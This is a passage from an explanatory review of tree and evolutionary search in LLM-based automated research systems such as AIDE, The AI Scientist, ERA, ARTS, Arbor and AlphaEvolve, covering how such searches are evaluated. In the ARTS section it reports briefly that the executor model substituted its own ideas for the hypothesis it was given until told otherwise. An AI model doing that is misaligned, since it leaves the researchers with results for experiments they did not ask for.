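# Tree search and evolutionary search in automated scientific discovery, and how to evaluate them

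## What is searched, what is scored and what counts as scientific value

Automated scientific discovery uses computer programs to do parts of research that people have traditionally done, such as proposing hypotheses, running experiments and writing up the results. In many recent systems, a large language model (a program trained on large amounts of text, which can write prose and code) makes the proposals. Other software runs and scores each proposal, and the scores affect what the model works on next. Some systems arrange their attempts as a branching tree, while others keep a population of attempts and derive new attempts from the better ones, by analogy with natural selection.

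The search methods are old. Yang and Cao (2026), in *Efficiency Matters in Autonomous Research*, trace them to game-playing programs, the automated design of neural networks and evolutionary computation. Earlier systems used a hand-designed generator or mutation rule to produce the next attempt, while newer ones use a language model. People disagree about how much this change matters. Fortune (2026) reported on autoresearch, a program by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy that repeatedly edits and reruns the training code of a small language model. Some critics said he had rediscovered part of AutoML, the automated tuning of machine-learning models that large laboratories have used for years. But AutoML tends to vary its models at random or by evolutionary rules, without an agent that can read papers and form a hypothesis about what to change, and Karpathy replied that some of its methods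 were not nearly as powerful.

### Research as a search

Suppose a team has a classifier, a program that sorts things into categories, which identifies whether a tomato leaf in a photograph is diseased. It is right about 80 per cent of the time. The team asks a language model for improvements, and the model suggests cropping out the background and rewrites the code to do so. A computer trains the new version and tests it on 1,000 photographs not used in training. It scores 82 per cent, so the system keeps the change and builds the next proposal on it. That proposal, a larger network, scores 79 per cent, so the system discards it. *Measuring the Creativity of Frontier LLMs in Automated Research* (2026) treats this keep-or-discard cycle as the general pattern of automated research.

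Each version of the classifier is a *candidate*, something the search proposes and scores. In other systems the candidate is a geometric construction, an experiment or a research idea. A candidate usually comes with a record of its history. In *Learning the ARTS of Search for Automated Discovery* (2026), that record includes the candidate's parent, the hypothesis behind it, its code, the logs of its run and its score.

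An *operator* is a step that turns existing candidates into a new one. *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning* (Toledo, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, 2025) uses operators that draft a first solution, debug a broken one, improve a working one, or combine two into a third. Most of these operators are written instructions to a language model. The *search policy* is the rule that decides which earlier candidate to build on next. In the leaf example, the policy is to always build on the best version so far.

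The *evaluator* is the code, model or person that scores a candidate. Toledo and colleagues write it as a function that assigns each candidate a number between 0 and 1, and note that this number is often a proxy because a candidate's true quality is typically not available. For example, the team wants to know how well the classifier will do on leaves that nobody has photographed yet, but can only test it on the photographs they have.

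The *search space* is the set of candidates that the problem's formulation lets the system reach. If the team lets the model edit the training code but not the photographs, no amount of searching will correct a mislabelled photograph. Changing the formulation can matter more than improving the search. In *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) worked on a problem in mathematical analysis where lower values are better. They first used the same formulation as AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's evolutionary coding system, and every method they tried reached 0.3521, slightly better than the earlier record of 0.3523. They then rewrote the problem to cover a larger class of functions, which the search systems had no means of doing, and every method reached 0.3482 on the same $20 budget.

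### Three ingredients that usually come together

Systems of this kind tend to combine three ingredients, and a good result from the whole does not reveal which of them produced it.

One ingredient of search is quantity. The team could ask the model for 100 improved classifiers in 100 separate conversations, score them all and keep the best. This is *independent sampling*, where the model never sees the results of earlier attempts. The second ingredient is feedback, where the team can include the code and results of earlier attempts in the prompt for the next one. The third is selection, which means using the scores to choose which earlier attempts the model can build on.

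A system can use feedback without selecting for quality. Gideoni and colleagues built one such method, sequential conditioned sampling. It generates a batch of programs, runs them, and then asks for another batch while showing the model a random handful of the programs that ran successfully. Among those, a good program is no more likely than a poor one to appear in the next prompt.

| Method | Draws many candidates | Shows the model earlier attempts | Chooses parents by score |
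|---|---|---|---|
| Independent sampling | Yes | No | No; the score only picks the final winner |
| Sequential conditioned sampling | Yes | Yes, at random from those that ran | No |
| Greedy hill-climbing | Yes | Yes | Yes, always the best so far |
| Tree search | Yes | Yes | Yes, often with a bonus for branches the search has tried less |
| Evolutionary search | Yes | Yes, one parent or several | Yes, better scorers more often; weak ones drop out of the population |

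In practice, the last three rows differ in what happens after a setback. Greedy hill-climbing discards any change that does not raise the score at once, so it stalls when every small change to the classifier makes it worse. A tree search can go back to a version that scored 78 per cent and develop it further. An evolutionary search keeps several versions and needs an extra rule for which of them survive. *Organon* (2026) accordingly divides evolutionary search into parent selection, variation, evaluation and survival.

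A method's name is a less reliable guide to how it works than its components are. AIDE, which writes machine-learning code for data-science competitions, stores its attempts as a tree. Toledo and colleagues nevertheless describe it as greedy search, because it only improves the highest-scoring candidate or repairs broken ones. *FML-bench* (Zou, Lam and colleagues, 2026) groups it with tree search, and Gideoni and colleagues call it a code evolution pipeline. All three descriptions are defensible, since "tree" may refer to how a system records its attempts or to how it chooses among them.

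A system can appear to be learning merely because it evaluates more candidates. Yang and Cao write the best score after *n* evaluations as R(*n*) = max(r₁, …, rₙ), where rᵢ is the score of the *i*-th candidate. R(*n*) can never fall under any method, including independent sampling, so a rising graph of the best score so far is no evidence that feedback or selection had any effect.

Measuring what selection adds requires an *equal-budget comparison*, in which every method gets the same model, prompt, search space and budget. Yang and Cao gave every search method the same language model and 500 evaluations per task. Zou and colleagues gave six research agents the same model, the same code editor and 100 experiments each, but each agent kept its own prompts, so they compared whole strategies rather than search policies alone. The unit of the budget also affects the comparison. Zou and colleagues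 count experiment runs, so an agent can think at length before each run without using more of its budget, whereas a limit in dollars would penalise it. Independent sampling does well under a limit in hours because all its candidates can run at the same time.

### Why the set that chooses the winner is not a test set

Machine-learning researchers divide their data into three parts. They train a classifier on the *training set*. They use scores on the *validation set* to guide the search or choose its winner. They use the *test set* only once, after the search and selection are finished, to measure the result.

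The 1,000 photographs in the example cannot serve as a test set, even though no version of the classifier trained on them, because every decision to keep or discard a version carries a little information from them into the code. After 100 such decisions, the surviving version has been kept partly because it is good and partly because it happens to suit those particular photographs. If 100 versions were all exactly 80 per cent accurate and their errors were independent, the best of them would still score about 83 per cent. The same thing happens if the team scores its five best versions on the test set and publishes the top scorer, because the team has then used the test set as a second validation set.

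A search guided by cross-validation still needs a separate test. Toledo and colleagues use this procedure in their searches. The computer splits the data into five parts, trains on four, scores on the fifth, and repeats until it has scored on each part. The average is steadier than a single score, but the search still uses it to pick the winner. Zou and colleagues build a separate test into their software. An agent sees only validation scores during its 100 experiments, and the software then runs the version with the best validation score once on data that the agent has never had access to.

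The difference between the winner's validation score and its test score is the *generalisation gap*. If the final classifier scores 84 per cent on validation and 82 on the test, the gap is two percentage points. The classifier still improves on the original 80, but by less than the validation score suggested. A test set also can't reveal failures on kinds of data it doesn't contain. If all the photographs came from one greenhouse, validation and test scores can agree closely even though the classifier fails everywhere else.

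### Exact checks, measurements, simulations and judgements

Evaluators differ greatly in how far their high scores can be trusted, and exact checkers are the most reliable. In one version of the circle-packing problem, the task is to place a given number of circles in a square of side 1, without overlaps, so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. A candidate is a list of centres and radii, and a short program can check whether the circles fit. Apart from rounding in the last decimal places, the score does not depend on chance. Even so, an exact check supports only a narrow claim. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (Li, 2026) pairs each kind of evidence with a claim that it supports and a stronger one that it does not. Passing a proof checker or a program test shows that a candidate meets the stated constraints, but does not automatically provide an explanation or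 a finding about the physical world.

Accuracy on a sample is a noisy measurement. A classifier with a true accuracy of 80 per cent will score between about 77.5 and 82.5 per cent on most samples of 1,000 photographs, so the two-point gain from cropping could be luck. Scoring both versions on the same photographs removes only some of this noise. Training adds more because it starts from random numbers, and a different starting number (the "seed") gives a slightly different classifier. *Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy* (2026) describes a system that first measures how much the score varies when only the seed changes. The system then reruns its best candidate with new seeds and credits the improvement only if the gain exceeds that variation by a set margin.

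Measuring scores this precisely is expensive. For programs that organise calls to a language model to solve problems from AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, Gideoni and colleagues estimated that reducing the standard deviation of the accuracy to half a percentage point would take more than 60 runs of every question, at over 20 times the usual cost. To spend less, they suggest scoring all candidates roughly and then carefully rescoring only the most promising ones. Even this may cost too much when a measurement needs a laboratory or a clinical trial, and Yang and Cao expect the number of affordable evaluations to become the main limit on such searches.

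A simulation can give the same answer every time and still be wrong if it leaves out something that matters in reality. *ArchAgent v2* (2026) reports an evolutionary search for better rules for data prefetching, in which a processor fetches data before a program needs it. On single-processor tasks, the search scored each rule on 60 million simulated instructions after a warm-up, and the finalists were then tested on 200 million, including workloads not used in the search. The longer runs can expose a rule that suits only short ones, but not a fault in the simulator, because both stages depend on simulation.

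Judgement is the weakest evaluator, but often the only one available, since no program can check whether a paper is good. The judge may be a scientist or a language model, and the answer depends heavily on how the question is worded. In *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026), the question about novelty asks how far hypotheses "generalize and introduce new, unseen, and interesting ideas". A hypothesis could be new but dull, or interesting but well known, yet the judge has to give a single answer covering all these qualities. *Scientist World* (2026) asks a language model to rate research attempts without seeing their scores, so that a high score can't influence the rating. However, its creativity rating still combines whether the idea was new with whether it worked.

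### What a higher score can leave unchanged

*Scientific value* here means correctness, novelty, explanation, generality and usefulness. *AutoResearch AI* (2026) instead lists novelty, validity, impact, reliability and provenance, and warns that a system can complete a whole research workflow while pursuing an unimportant question. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) has a longer list and recommends reporting each item separately, because a single score would hide the trade-offs between them. The leaf classifier shows why this is good advice. Suppose the search ends with a version that scores 84 per cent, four points better than the original.

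The claim that the new version recognises disease better may be wrong. Perhaps the same plants appear in both the training and validation photographs, and the new version has memorised the plants.

Even if the improvement is real, it may not be new, since cropping out the background is a standard technique. *Measuring the Creativity of Frontier LLMs in Automated Research* borrows a distinction from the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden between ideas that are new to whoever has them and ideas that are new in human history. A search can produce many ideas of the first kind by rediscovering what is already in textbooks.

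The score also doesn't explain why a version did well. If the winning version changed the cropping, the network size and the training schedule together, nobody knows which change helped, or why. The team might have learned more by investigating why the discarded larger network did worse.

The classifier may also fail to generalize, for example if it depends on the lighting in one greenhouse. And it may be less useful than the version it replaced. If most leaves are healthy, a classifier can gain accuracy by raising fewer false alarms while missing more diseased plants, and a grower would probably prefer the old version.

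Any system that searches by score runs two risks. The first is selecting for *benchmark-specific gains*, improvements that disappear when the data, task, scale or evaluator changes. A search keeps the candidates that score well, so if the evaluator has a flaw, a longer search has more chances to find it. The second risk is *superficial novelty*, a difference in wording, code or combination that adds no new method or knowledge. *An Axiomatic Benchmark for Evaluation of Scientific Novelty Metrics* (2026) warns that without reliable measures of novelty, automated research systems could optimise for what only looks new. Testing on new photographs from another greenhouse would help to expose a benchmark-specific gain, but it would not show whether the method was already in the literature.

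## How tree search explores research directions

A tree search stores every candidate it has tried as a *node* and links each node to its *parent*, the candidate it was made from. The candidates made from a node are its *children*, and a node with all its descendants is a *branch*. The *root* is the starting point, often an empty file or a simple baseline program. *Expanding* a node means applying an operator to it and adding the result as a child. Systems differ in what they store at a node, how they choose which node to expand and what they do when a node's code crashes.

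### AIDE: draft, debug and improve

Many later systems use AIDE as a point of comparison. Jiang, Schmidt and colleagues (*AIDE*, 2025) designed it for competitions like those on the data-science website Kaggle, where entrants receive a dataset and a scoring rule and the best predictions win. They write the problem as s* = arg max h(s), where s is a Python script, h(s) is its validation score and s* is the script that scores highest. The score depends only on the script and not on the steps that led to it, so AIDE can continue from any earlier script without showing the language model the whole history. Agents that add every past action to the prompt eventually fill the model's context window, the limited amount of text it can process at once.

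Each round of AIDE has four steps:

1. The search policy picks a script from the tree.
2. The language model receives that script with a short summary of earlier attempts, and writes a new script.
3. The computer runs the new script and records its score or its error message.
4. AIDE adds the new script to the tree as a child of the old one.

After a set number of rounds, AIDE returns the highest-scoring script in the tree.

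The policy in step 1 is a fixed rule. If the tree has fewer first drafts than the user asked for, AIDE has the model write another from scratch. Otherwise, if a broken script still has repair attempts left, AIDE has the model debug it. If there is nothing to draft or repair, AIDE usually improves the best working script.

Suppose the team with the tomato classifier asks for three drafts and allows two repairs in a row. The first draft scores 78 per cent, the second crashes and the third scores 74. In round four the model repairs the second draft, which then runs and scores 80. In round five AIDE improves that script, because it is now the best. If both repairs had failed, AIDE would have left the broken script in the tree, never returned to it, and improved the draft that scored 78 instead. It would then have abandoned the idea behind the broken script, even if the idea was good.

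When several broken scripts are eligible for repair, AIDE picks one at random. *Illuminating LLM Coding Agents* (2025), which visualises AIDE's behaviour, describes runs of 30 nodes. With so few nodes, the first drafts matter a lot because only they start from scratch. In the example, AIDE does not return to the drafts that scored 78 and 74 while a descendant of the repaired script is in the lead.

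When AIDE improves a script, it tells the model to make exactly one change, such as switching the optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the network's weights during training). Jiang and colleagues chose this so that they could measure the effect of each change directly. This makes it easier to tell which change helped, but a single run still can't distinguish a small improvement from noise.

### The AI Scientist: four tree searches in a row

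AIDE is given a task and a metric. The AI Scientist, which Sakana AI developed with several universities, also proposes the research question and writes the paper. *The AI Scientist-v2* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2025) introduced its tree search, and *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026) gives a fuller account. The "template-free" version writes its own starting code, whereas an earlier version extended a program that people supplied.

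A user names an area of machine learning, and a language model builds an archive of ideas for it. Each idea resembles the abstract of a paper, with a problem, a proposed method and an expected result. The model then searches academic databases, revises the ideas based on what it finds and discards those that are too close to published work. This filter should catch ideas that others have described in similar terms, but it may miss an old method under a new name.

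An idea that survives goes through four stages of experiments, each with its own tree.

| Stage | What the experiments do | When the stage ends |
|---|---|---|
| Initial investigation | Get a basic version of the experiment to run | A working prototype runs successfully |
| Tuning | Adjust settings such as the learning rate | Training curves settle and the code runs on at least two datasets |
| Research agenda | Carry out the main experiments for the idea | The computing budget runs out |
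| Ablations | Remove or change one component at a time to see what it contributes | The computing budget runs out |

Within a stage, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 begins each node by writing a plan and a program. The program may run for up to an hour. If it crashes, the system saves the error message and marks the node "buggy". If it finishes, the system plots the results and OpenAI's GPT-4o, which can read images, critiques the plots. The system also marks the node buggy if a plot is misleading or unlabelled, even if the experiment was sound. The finished node contains the plan, the code, any error message, the running time, the measurements, the plots and the comments on both code and plots.

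The system then picks several nodes to expand in parallel. With a preset probability, it picks a buggy node and tries to repair it. Otherwise, it picks a working node and tries to improve it. GPT-4o chooses among the working nodes, considering their measurements, how training went and how good the plots are. At the end of each stage, a language-model evaluator compares all nodes without children and selects the most promising one. That node becomes the root of the next stage's tree, and the system drops the other branches.

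So in every stage a language model judges which node is best, using the measured score as only part of its evidence. *EvoScientist* (2026) describes a system with almost the same four stages that instead passes on the code with the best recorded result. An attractive graph is less likely to influence a choice based on the score alone, but this rule works badly in some stages. In an ablation, the researcher may learn most from the version that scores worst, because its poor score shows that the missing component mattered.

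The AI Scientist can also rerun an experiment with different random seeds and report the average and the spread, which gives its judge better evidence than a single run, which could be lucky. Before sending three papers to a workshop, Yamada and colleagues selected the most promising outputs by hand at each stage, checking among other things that the code implemented the idea.

### The UCT rule: when to try a neglected branch

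AIDE's policy neglects every branch except the leading one. A widely used alternative is UCT (upper confidence bounds applied to trees), which gives extra credit to branches that the search has seldom tried. It is best known from programs that play board games. The search calculates this value for each branch and picks the highest:

mean score + c × √(ln N / n)

*n* is the number of visits to the branch, *N* is the total across all branches, and ln is the natural logarithm. The constant *c* sets how much weight exploration gets. A branch's second term shrinks each time the search visits that branch and slowly grows while it visits others.

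For example, a search might have visited three branches 10 times, 3 times and once, with mean scores of 0.80, 0.74 and 0.70 respectively. *N* is then 14, and ln 14 is about 2.64.

| Branch | Mean score | Visits | √(ln N / n) | Value at c = 0.05 | Value at c = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 10 | 0.514 | **0.826** | 0.851 |
| B | 0.74 | 3 | 0.938 | 0.787 | 0.834 |
| C | 0.70 | 1 | 1.625 | 0.781 | **0.862** |

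With *c* = 0.05, the search continues with A, the branch with the best average, but with *c* = 0.1 it picks C, which has the worst. It switches from A to C at a *c* of about 0.09, and no value of *c* would make it pick B at this point.

Which branch the search visits next depends on a single result. Suppose c is 0.1 and the new candidate in C scores 0.72. C's mean rises to 0.71 but its bonus falls, so its value drops to 0.826 and the search returns to A, which is now at 0.852. If the new candidate had scored 0.90, C's value would have been 0.916 and the search would have stayed there. When each visit takes an hour of training, a neglected branch may not get many more visits.

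The constant *c* in UCT also has to suit the scale of the scores. If the team recorded accuracy as 80, 74 and 70 instead of 0.80, 0.74 and 0.70, *c* would have to be a hundred times larger to have the same effect. Using the mean score is less natural in research than in a game, where it estimates how well a move tends to work out. A research team keeps only its best candidate, so a branch with one excellent result and nine failures can be worth more than its mean suggests.

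### ERA: any node in the tree, and ideas from outside it

Google's Empirical Research Assistance (ERA) changes the rule in both respects. Aygün, Belyaeva and colleagues built it for scientific programs whose output a computer can score, such as ones that forecast hospital admissions (*An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software*, 2025). The work appeared in Nature in May 2026, according to *Empirical Research Assistance (ERA)* (Dorfman and Brenner, 2026).

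A game-playing program starts at the root of its tree and chooses one child at each level until it reaches a position it has not yet explored. It can do this because each position has a limited list of legal moves. A language model can rewrite a program in endless ways, so no node ever runs out of possible children. ERA therefore compares all the nodes in the tree at every step, however old they are, and expands the one with the highest value of

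rank score + c × (1 / T) × √V_total / (1 + V)

*T* is the number of nodes in the tree. *V* is the node's visit count, which equals 1 plus its number of descendants, and *V_total* is the sum of all the visit counts. The documentation for Google Research's *ERA* code calls this method Flat UCB Tree Search, "flat" because it chooses nodes without regard to their level in the tree.

With 100 nodes, a total of 400 visits and c = 1, a node without children gets a bonus of 0.01 × 20 / 2 = 0.1. A node with 19 descendants gets 0.01 × 20 / 21, or about 0.01. If the ranks run evenly from 0 for the worst program to 1 for the best, the difference equals about nine places in the ranking. ERA will therefore expand a program without children before a heavily used one that ranks slightly higher, but it won't expand a very poor program just because it has no children.

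The rank depends on the node's own score, not an average over its branch, so a good program doesn't lose rank when its children fail. Ranks also let Aygün and colleagues use the same *c* for tasks whose scores have different units. They tuned *c* on 16 Kaggle competitions and found that 1 worked well. The drawback is that a program ranks the same whether it is barely or far ahead of the next one. A branch that stops improving loses priority, but ERA never deletes it, so the search can come back to it. Scores typically level off after 300 to 1,000 nodes.

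During the tree search, the language model only rewrites code. Broader research ideas come from the prompt, and Aygün and colleagues obtained them in several ways. To combine measurements of single cells from different laboratories, they had Google's Gemini summarise papers on nine published methods and ran separate searches with each summary in the prompt. To forecast COVID-19 admissions, they used short descriptions that competing teams had published of their models. They also asked two AI research tools, Gemini Deep Research and AI co-scientist, for new ideas and filtered the suggestions by hand.

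Research directions also came from combining existing methods. The researchers took the best program from each of 11 searches on the single-cell problem and had Gemini explain the similarities and differences between the methods in each of the 55 possible pairs. They put each explanation into the prompt of a new search with an instruction to combine the best parts of both methods, and 24 of the 55 hybrids scored better than both original methods.

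ERA therefore works at two levels. Each tree explores ways to program one idea, and the ideas are chosen outside the trees, where people decide which papers to summarise and when to combine methods. A weak first program for an idea is less of a problem than in AIDE, because each idea gets its own tree of several hundred nodes. However, every idea then needs a full search, and a single-cell search with 500 nodes took about seven hours.

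### When a low score reflects the code and not the idea

If ideas compete within one tree, a score can mislead in a way that none of these formulas corrects, because it measures only one implementation of an idea. *AIM* (2026) separates a space of ideas, written in ordinary language, from a space of programs. An implementation step turns an idea *x* into a program *g*(*x*), which the computer runs and scores. *AIM* assumes for simplicity that each idea leads to exactly one program, but in practice a language model that implements the same idea twice may produce a good program and a bad one.

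*Learning the ARTS of Search for Automated Discovery* objects to searching by score alone. A node's score combines the merit of its hypothesis with the quality of its code, so the search will tend to select a modest idea in polished code over a better idea in rough code. In the paper's example, an untuned transformer can score below an LSTM, an older kind of neural network for sequences such as text. A score-based search will then keep refining LSTMs even if the transformer would have scored higher after tuning.

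In the UCT example, branch C could be the transformer. With *c* = 0.05, the search does not revisit it. With a larger *c*, the search visits C again, but the formula does not account for why C did badly, so the search may try a new variation when the code needed a repair.

The paper's remedy is ARTS, a system in which a reasoning model reads the evidence and decides what to try next. This model, OpenAI's o3, is called the "scientist", and Google's Gemini 3 Flash is the "executor". Before the search begins, the scientist reads the data, the baseline code and the scoring script. At each step it receives a list of all the nodes with their scores and hypotheses, and it can open any node to read the code, training curves and program output. It then chooses a node to build on and proposes several hypotheses, with a probability for each. A separate program draws one at random, because a model that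 picks from its own list tends to take the first item. The executor then writes and runs the code, with instructions to implement the hypothesis as given. Without those instructions, it substituted other ideas.

A task on classifying brain recordings shows the difference. The score is the distance between predicted and true probabilities, so lower is better, and the baseline is 1.462. ARTS converted the recordings into images of their frequencies, trained an image-recognition network on them and scored 0.557. Its next two experiments, a different network and a way of distorting the training images, scored 0.702 and 0.565, both worse. AIRA, a tree search that chooses by score and uses agents from Toledo and colleagues, left this approach after similar setbacks and turned to hand-designed features, where later attempts scored 4.08 and 9.43. The scientist in ARTS saw in the logs that the error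 was still falling when training stopped. It concluded that the networks needed longer training, stayed with the approach and eventually reached 0.467.

The cause can be even more trivial. On a task about finding ink in scans of ancient scrolls, one candidate scored only 0.165 because its training script set the validation set size to zero. The scientist found the line in the log and had it corrected.

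*Learning the ARTS of Search for Automated Discovery* compares ARTS with AIRA, MLEvolve (an evolutionary method) and a linear search, which has no branches. Each method had three eight-hour runs on each of 22 machine-learning tasks. ARTS had the best average on 16 tasks, counting two ties, and its mean score was 15.3 per cent higher than the strongest competitor's, on a scale where 0 is the baseline and 1 is the best human result. It trailed the best competitor for the first hour or two and overtook it later. Some of the wins are very narrow. On the scroll task, ARTS averaged 0.551 and MLEvolve 0.549, a difference much smaller than the variation between runs. All these results use the best validation score from each run, not a test score.

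It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from the search procedure and how much from o3. All the methods used the same executor, but when the scientist was Qwen3-4B, a much smaller model, ARTS did worse on average than both AIRA and MLEvolve on three tasks that involve learning to play games or control a simulated vehicle. ARTS seems to need a scientist model that is good at interpreting logs. When the researchers removed parts of the system, performance dropped most without the initial study of the task or the random draw among hypotheses. The parts they list don't include the scientist's choice of node, so it is uncertain how much that choice contributes on its own.

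ARTS also tried a wider range of ideas. The researchers labelled 111 expansions by hand and judged that 45 per cent of those by ARTS introduced a completely new hypothesis, against 3 per cent for AIRA and none for MLEvolve. The difference was smaller when another language model sorted all the hypotheses into eight types, with ARTS covering 4.43 types per run and MLEvolve 4.05.

For searches whose records are too long for the context window, a variant of ARTS trains the scientist model during the search. The model gets a reward of 1 if its experiment scores in the top 30 per cent of those so far, 0 if it only matches or beats the baseline, and a penalty if it scores below the baseline or fails to run. On the 12 tasks tested, this training raised Qwen3-4B's mean score from 0.72 to 1.01, and the trained model matched or beat o3 on about half of them at a fifth of the running cost. However, the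 training partly brings back the original difficulty, because the model learns from scores that reflect both the idea and the code that implements it.

Some support for model-led navigation comes from outside scientific discovery. Li, Cheng and colleagues (2026) argue in *TreeFlex* that a fixed score for a node soon becomes inaccurate, because the node's usefulness changes as other branches produce new evidence. Their system does not score nodes. Instead, one language model reads a short summary of every node, picks one and writes an instruction for what to do there. After training, the system fixed 54.9 per cent of the problems in a set of real software faults, compared with 43.3 per cent for a rival system that delegates work to side branches and then condenses the results. Li and colleagues did not compare it with a tree search that uses a fixed rule such as UCT, so the result is clearer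 evidence for keeping a tree than for letting the model choose the node.

### Trees of hypotheses

ARTS still attaches each hypothesis to a particular version of the code, whereas Arbor builds its tree from the hypotheses themselves. *Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* (Jin, Hu and colleagues, 2026) defines a node as a hypothesis, an insight and metadata. The hypothesis is a testable claim about how to improve the program. The insight is a short lesson from the evidence so far. The metadata records the node's status and score and points to the code that tested the hypothesis.

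Nodes near the root are broad directions, and nodes further down are specific experiments. For the tomato classifier, one direction might start from the idea that irrelevant parts of the photographs mislead the network. Below it might be two testable hypotheses: that cropping out the background will help, and that correcting for the greenhouse lighting will help.

A language model, called the coordinator, runs the search in cycles. It reads the current tree, picks a direction and adds new hypotheses beneath it. Then it selects some of the untested hypotheses, and may choose one because it is promising or because its failure would settle an open question. Separate executors test the selected hypotheses in parallel, each on its own copy of the code, and report a score, what happened and a lesson. The coordinator adds these to the tree and revises the insights at every level above. For example,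 if cropping helped only where soil was visible, the coordinator might record in the parent node that the background matters mostly in outdoor photographs. Finally, it drops any directions that the evidence has contradicted and decides whether to adopt the best new program. By default, a run has 20 cycles and the tree is two levels deep.

An executor may debug its own code, but it may not change the hypothesis. Jin and colleagues point out that if it did, its score would no longer be evidence about the node. The executor also checks that the changed part of the program actually ran, so that the hypothesis isn't judged on a run that never tested it. The test can still be unfair if the executor tuned the new code less well than the old.

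In AIDE and ERA, a child starts from its parent's code, but in Arbor every executor starts from the best program adopted so far, wherever its hypothesis sits in the tree. Arbor's branches therefore record how ideas relate, while the code develops along a single line of accepted improvements. Successes from different directions can build on each other, but scores from different cycles are harder to compare. For example, if the team adopts cropping in the third cycle, a lighting correction in the fifth may look useless because cropping has already removed most of the problem.

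Before adopting a program, Arbor compares it with the current best on held-out data that the executors do not use. This should reject many programs that score better only on the validation set. But the comparison can happen in every cycle, and its outcome decides which program later experiments build on, so the held-out data becomes a second validation set in the sense of the previous section.

The reasoning needed to maintain such a tree also costs money. *PrimeScientist* (2026) describes a similar tree whose nodes are research plans. At each step, the system can either carry out an untested plan or use the results of a tested one to write an alternative. The text that the models process for both purposes counts toward its budget, so every plan it writes leaves less for experiments.

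Arbor's written lessons carry more information than a number because they can record the conditions under which an idea worked. They can also spread mistakes. If an executor stops training too early and wrongly concludes that an idea doesn't work, the coordinator may pass that conclusion up the tree and drop related, untested hypotheses.

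## How evolutionary loops improve programs and agents

Before language models, people had to hand-write the rules that an evolutionary search uses to mutate and combine programs. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) argue in *AlphaEvolve* that such rules are hard to design and may miss important properties of the problem. A language model can replace these rules because it was trained on enough code to suggest sensible changes in almost any field.

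Google DeepMind's FunSearch was an early system of this kind. It evolved a single Python function of at most 10 to 20 lines, and each evaluation had to finish within 20 minutes on one processor. Its language model was small and trained only on code, and the prompt contained little besides earlier solutions. Each run sampled the model millions of times. FunSearch found new constructions for the cap set problem, a question in combinatorics, and better rules for packing items into bins.

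AlphaEvolve, its successor, evolves whole files of up to hundreds of lines in any programming language. An evaluation can take hours on many machines, so candidate programs can train neural networks. The prompt can contain research papers, program output and advice from the user, and the search can optimize several metrics at once. AlphaEvolve needs thousands of samples instead of millions. Novikov and colleagues attribute the wider range of problems it can handle to the combination of these changes and much stronger language models.

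### One cycle of AlphaEvolve

The user supplies a working program, marks the parts that AlphaEvolve may change and writes a function that scores the result. Novikov and colleagues illustrate the cycle with an image classifier, much like the one for tomato leaves:

1. The database supplies a parent program and some other programs as inspiration.
2. AlphaEvolve builds a prompt from these programs, their scores and some instructions. In the example, the parent is right on 86.2 per cent of images and an older program on 79.6 per cent.
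3. The language model replies with edits, each of which quotes the lines to remove and gives their replacement. Here it adds layers to the network and switches to a different optimiser.
4. AlphaEvolve applies the edits to the parent to make a child program.
5. The evaluator runs the child and returns its scores.
6. The database stores the child and its scores, and may supply it as a parent in a later cycle.

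AlphaEvolve runs many cycles at the same time. It uses two models, a fast one (Gemini 2.0 Flash) to produce many suggestions and a stronger one (Gemini 2.0 Pro) to produce occasional better ones. To save computing time, it can run a new program on small, easy tests first and move to harder ones only if the program does well. The user can also have a language model grade qualities that are hard to measure in code, such as simplicity.

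Scoring programs on extra metrics often helped even when the researchers cared about only one. Novikov and colleagues suggest this may be because programs that score high on different metrics tend to work differently, so the prompt contains more varied examples. They did not test this explanation separately.

To find out which parts of the system matter, they removed parts one at a time and reran the search three times with different random seeds. They did this on two problems: finding ways to multiply matrices with fewer multiplications, and fitting as many spheres as possible around a central one. On the matrix problem, they tried five reduced versions:

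- no evolution, where the model always starts from the original program;
- no background information in the prompt;
- no evolution of the prompts themselves, which AlphaEvolve can otherwise improve alongside the programs;
- changes to only one function (the one that measures error) instead of the whole file;
- only a small language model.

On the sphere problem, they tried only the first two ablations. Every reduced version did worse than the full system. However, the version without evolution both hid earlier attempts from the model and stopped scores from influencing what it built on. A comparison with sequential conditioned sampling, which shows the model random earlier programs, would have separated these two effects. The ablations therefore support building on earlier programs in some way, but they don't show that choosing parents by score helps.

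### How populations keep variety

A search that always keeps the highest scorers can fill its population with near-copies of one program. AlphaEvolve's database combines two remedies for this, but Novikov and colleagues give few details about how it combines them.

One way to keep the population diverse is to divide it into *islands*, groups that evolve separately. Most designs occasionally move a few programs between islands. A strong program can take over its own island quickly, but the other islands have time to develop different approaches before its descendants arrive.

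The other is MAP-Elites, which sorts programs into types, called niches, and keeps the best of each type. Suppose the tomato team sorts its classifiers by network size (large or small) and by whether they crop the photographs. The best large network without cropping scores 82 per cent, and the best small network with cropping scores 76 per cent. If the team then tries a small network with cropping that scores 77 per cent and a large network without cropping that scores 81 per cent, MAP-Elites keeps only the small one, because it beats the best of its type and the large one doesn't.

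The result depends on how the system defines a type of program. *SpecEvo* (Ha, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes each program with 16 numbers. Eight measure the structure of its code, and eight come from a language model's description of its strategy. The archive has 50 places, and a new program competes only with the one it most resembles. Two programs that do the same thing could therefore end up in different places if the language model describes them differently.

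Population size matters too. *ThetaEvolve* (Wang, Su and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a small language model and OpenEvolve, an open-source version of AlphaEvolve. With a database of 70 programs, the search improved faster at first because the best programs became parents more often. After about 20,000 generated programs it gained little more, and searches with larger databases, of up to 10,000 programs, overtook it. The larger databases also had more islands, so the experiment can't separate the effect of size from the effect of more islands.

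Wang and colleagues also found that OpenEvolve's score on the circle-packing problem depended heavily on how many programs it generated. The best known sum of radii for 26 circles is about 2.636, and the starting program scored 0.96. OpenEvolve reached an average of 1.10 after 512 new programs and 2.13 after 307,200.

### Choosing parents by rank

A varied population is of little use if the same program is always the parent. AIRA2, from Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026), is an evolutionary search for machine-learning competitions. It ranks the *N* candidates in its population from 1 (the best) to *N* and picks candidate *i*, with rank *r*ᵢ, with probability

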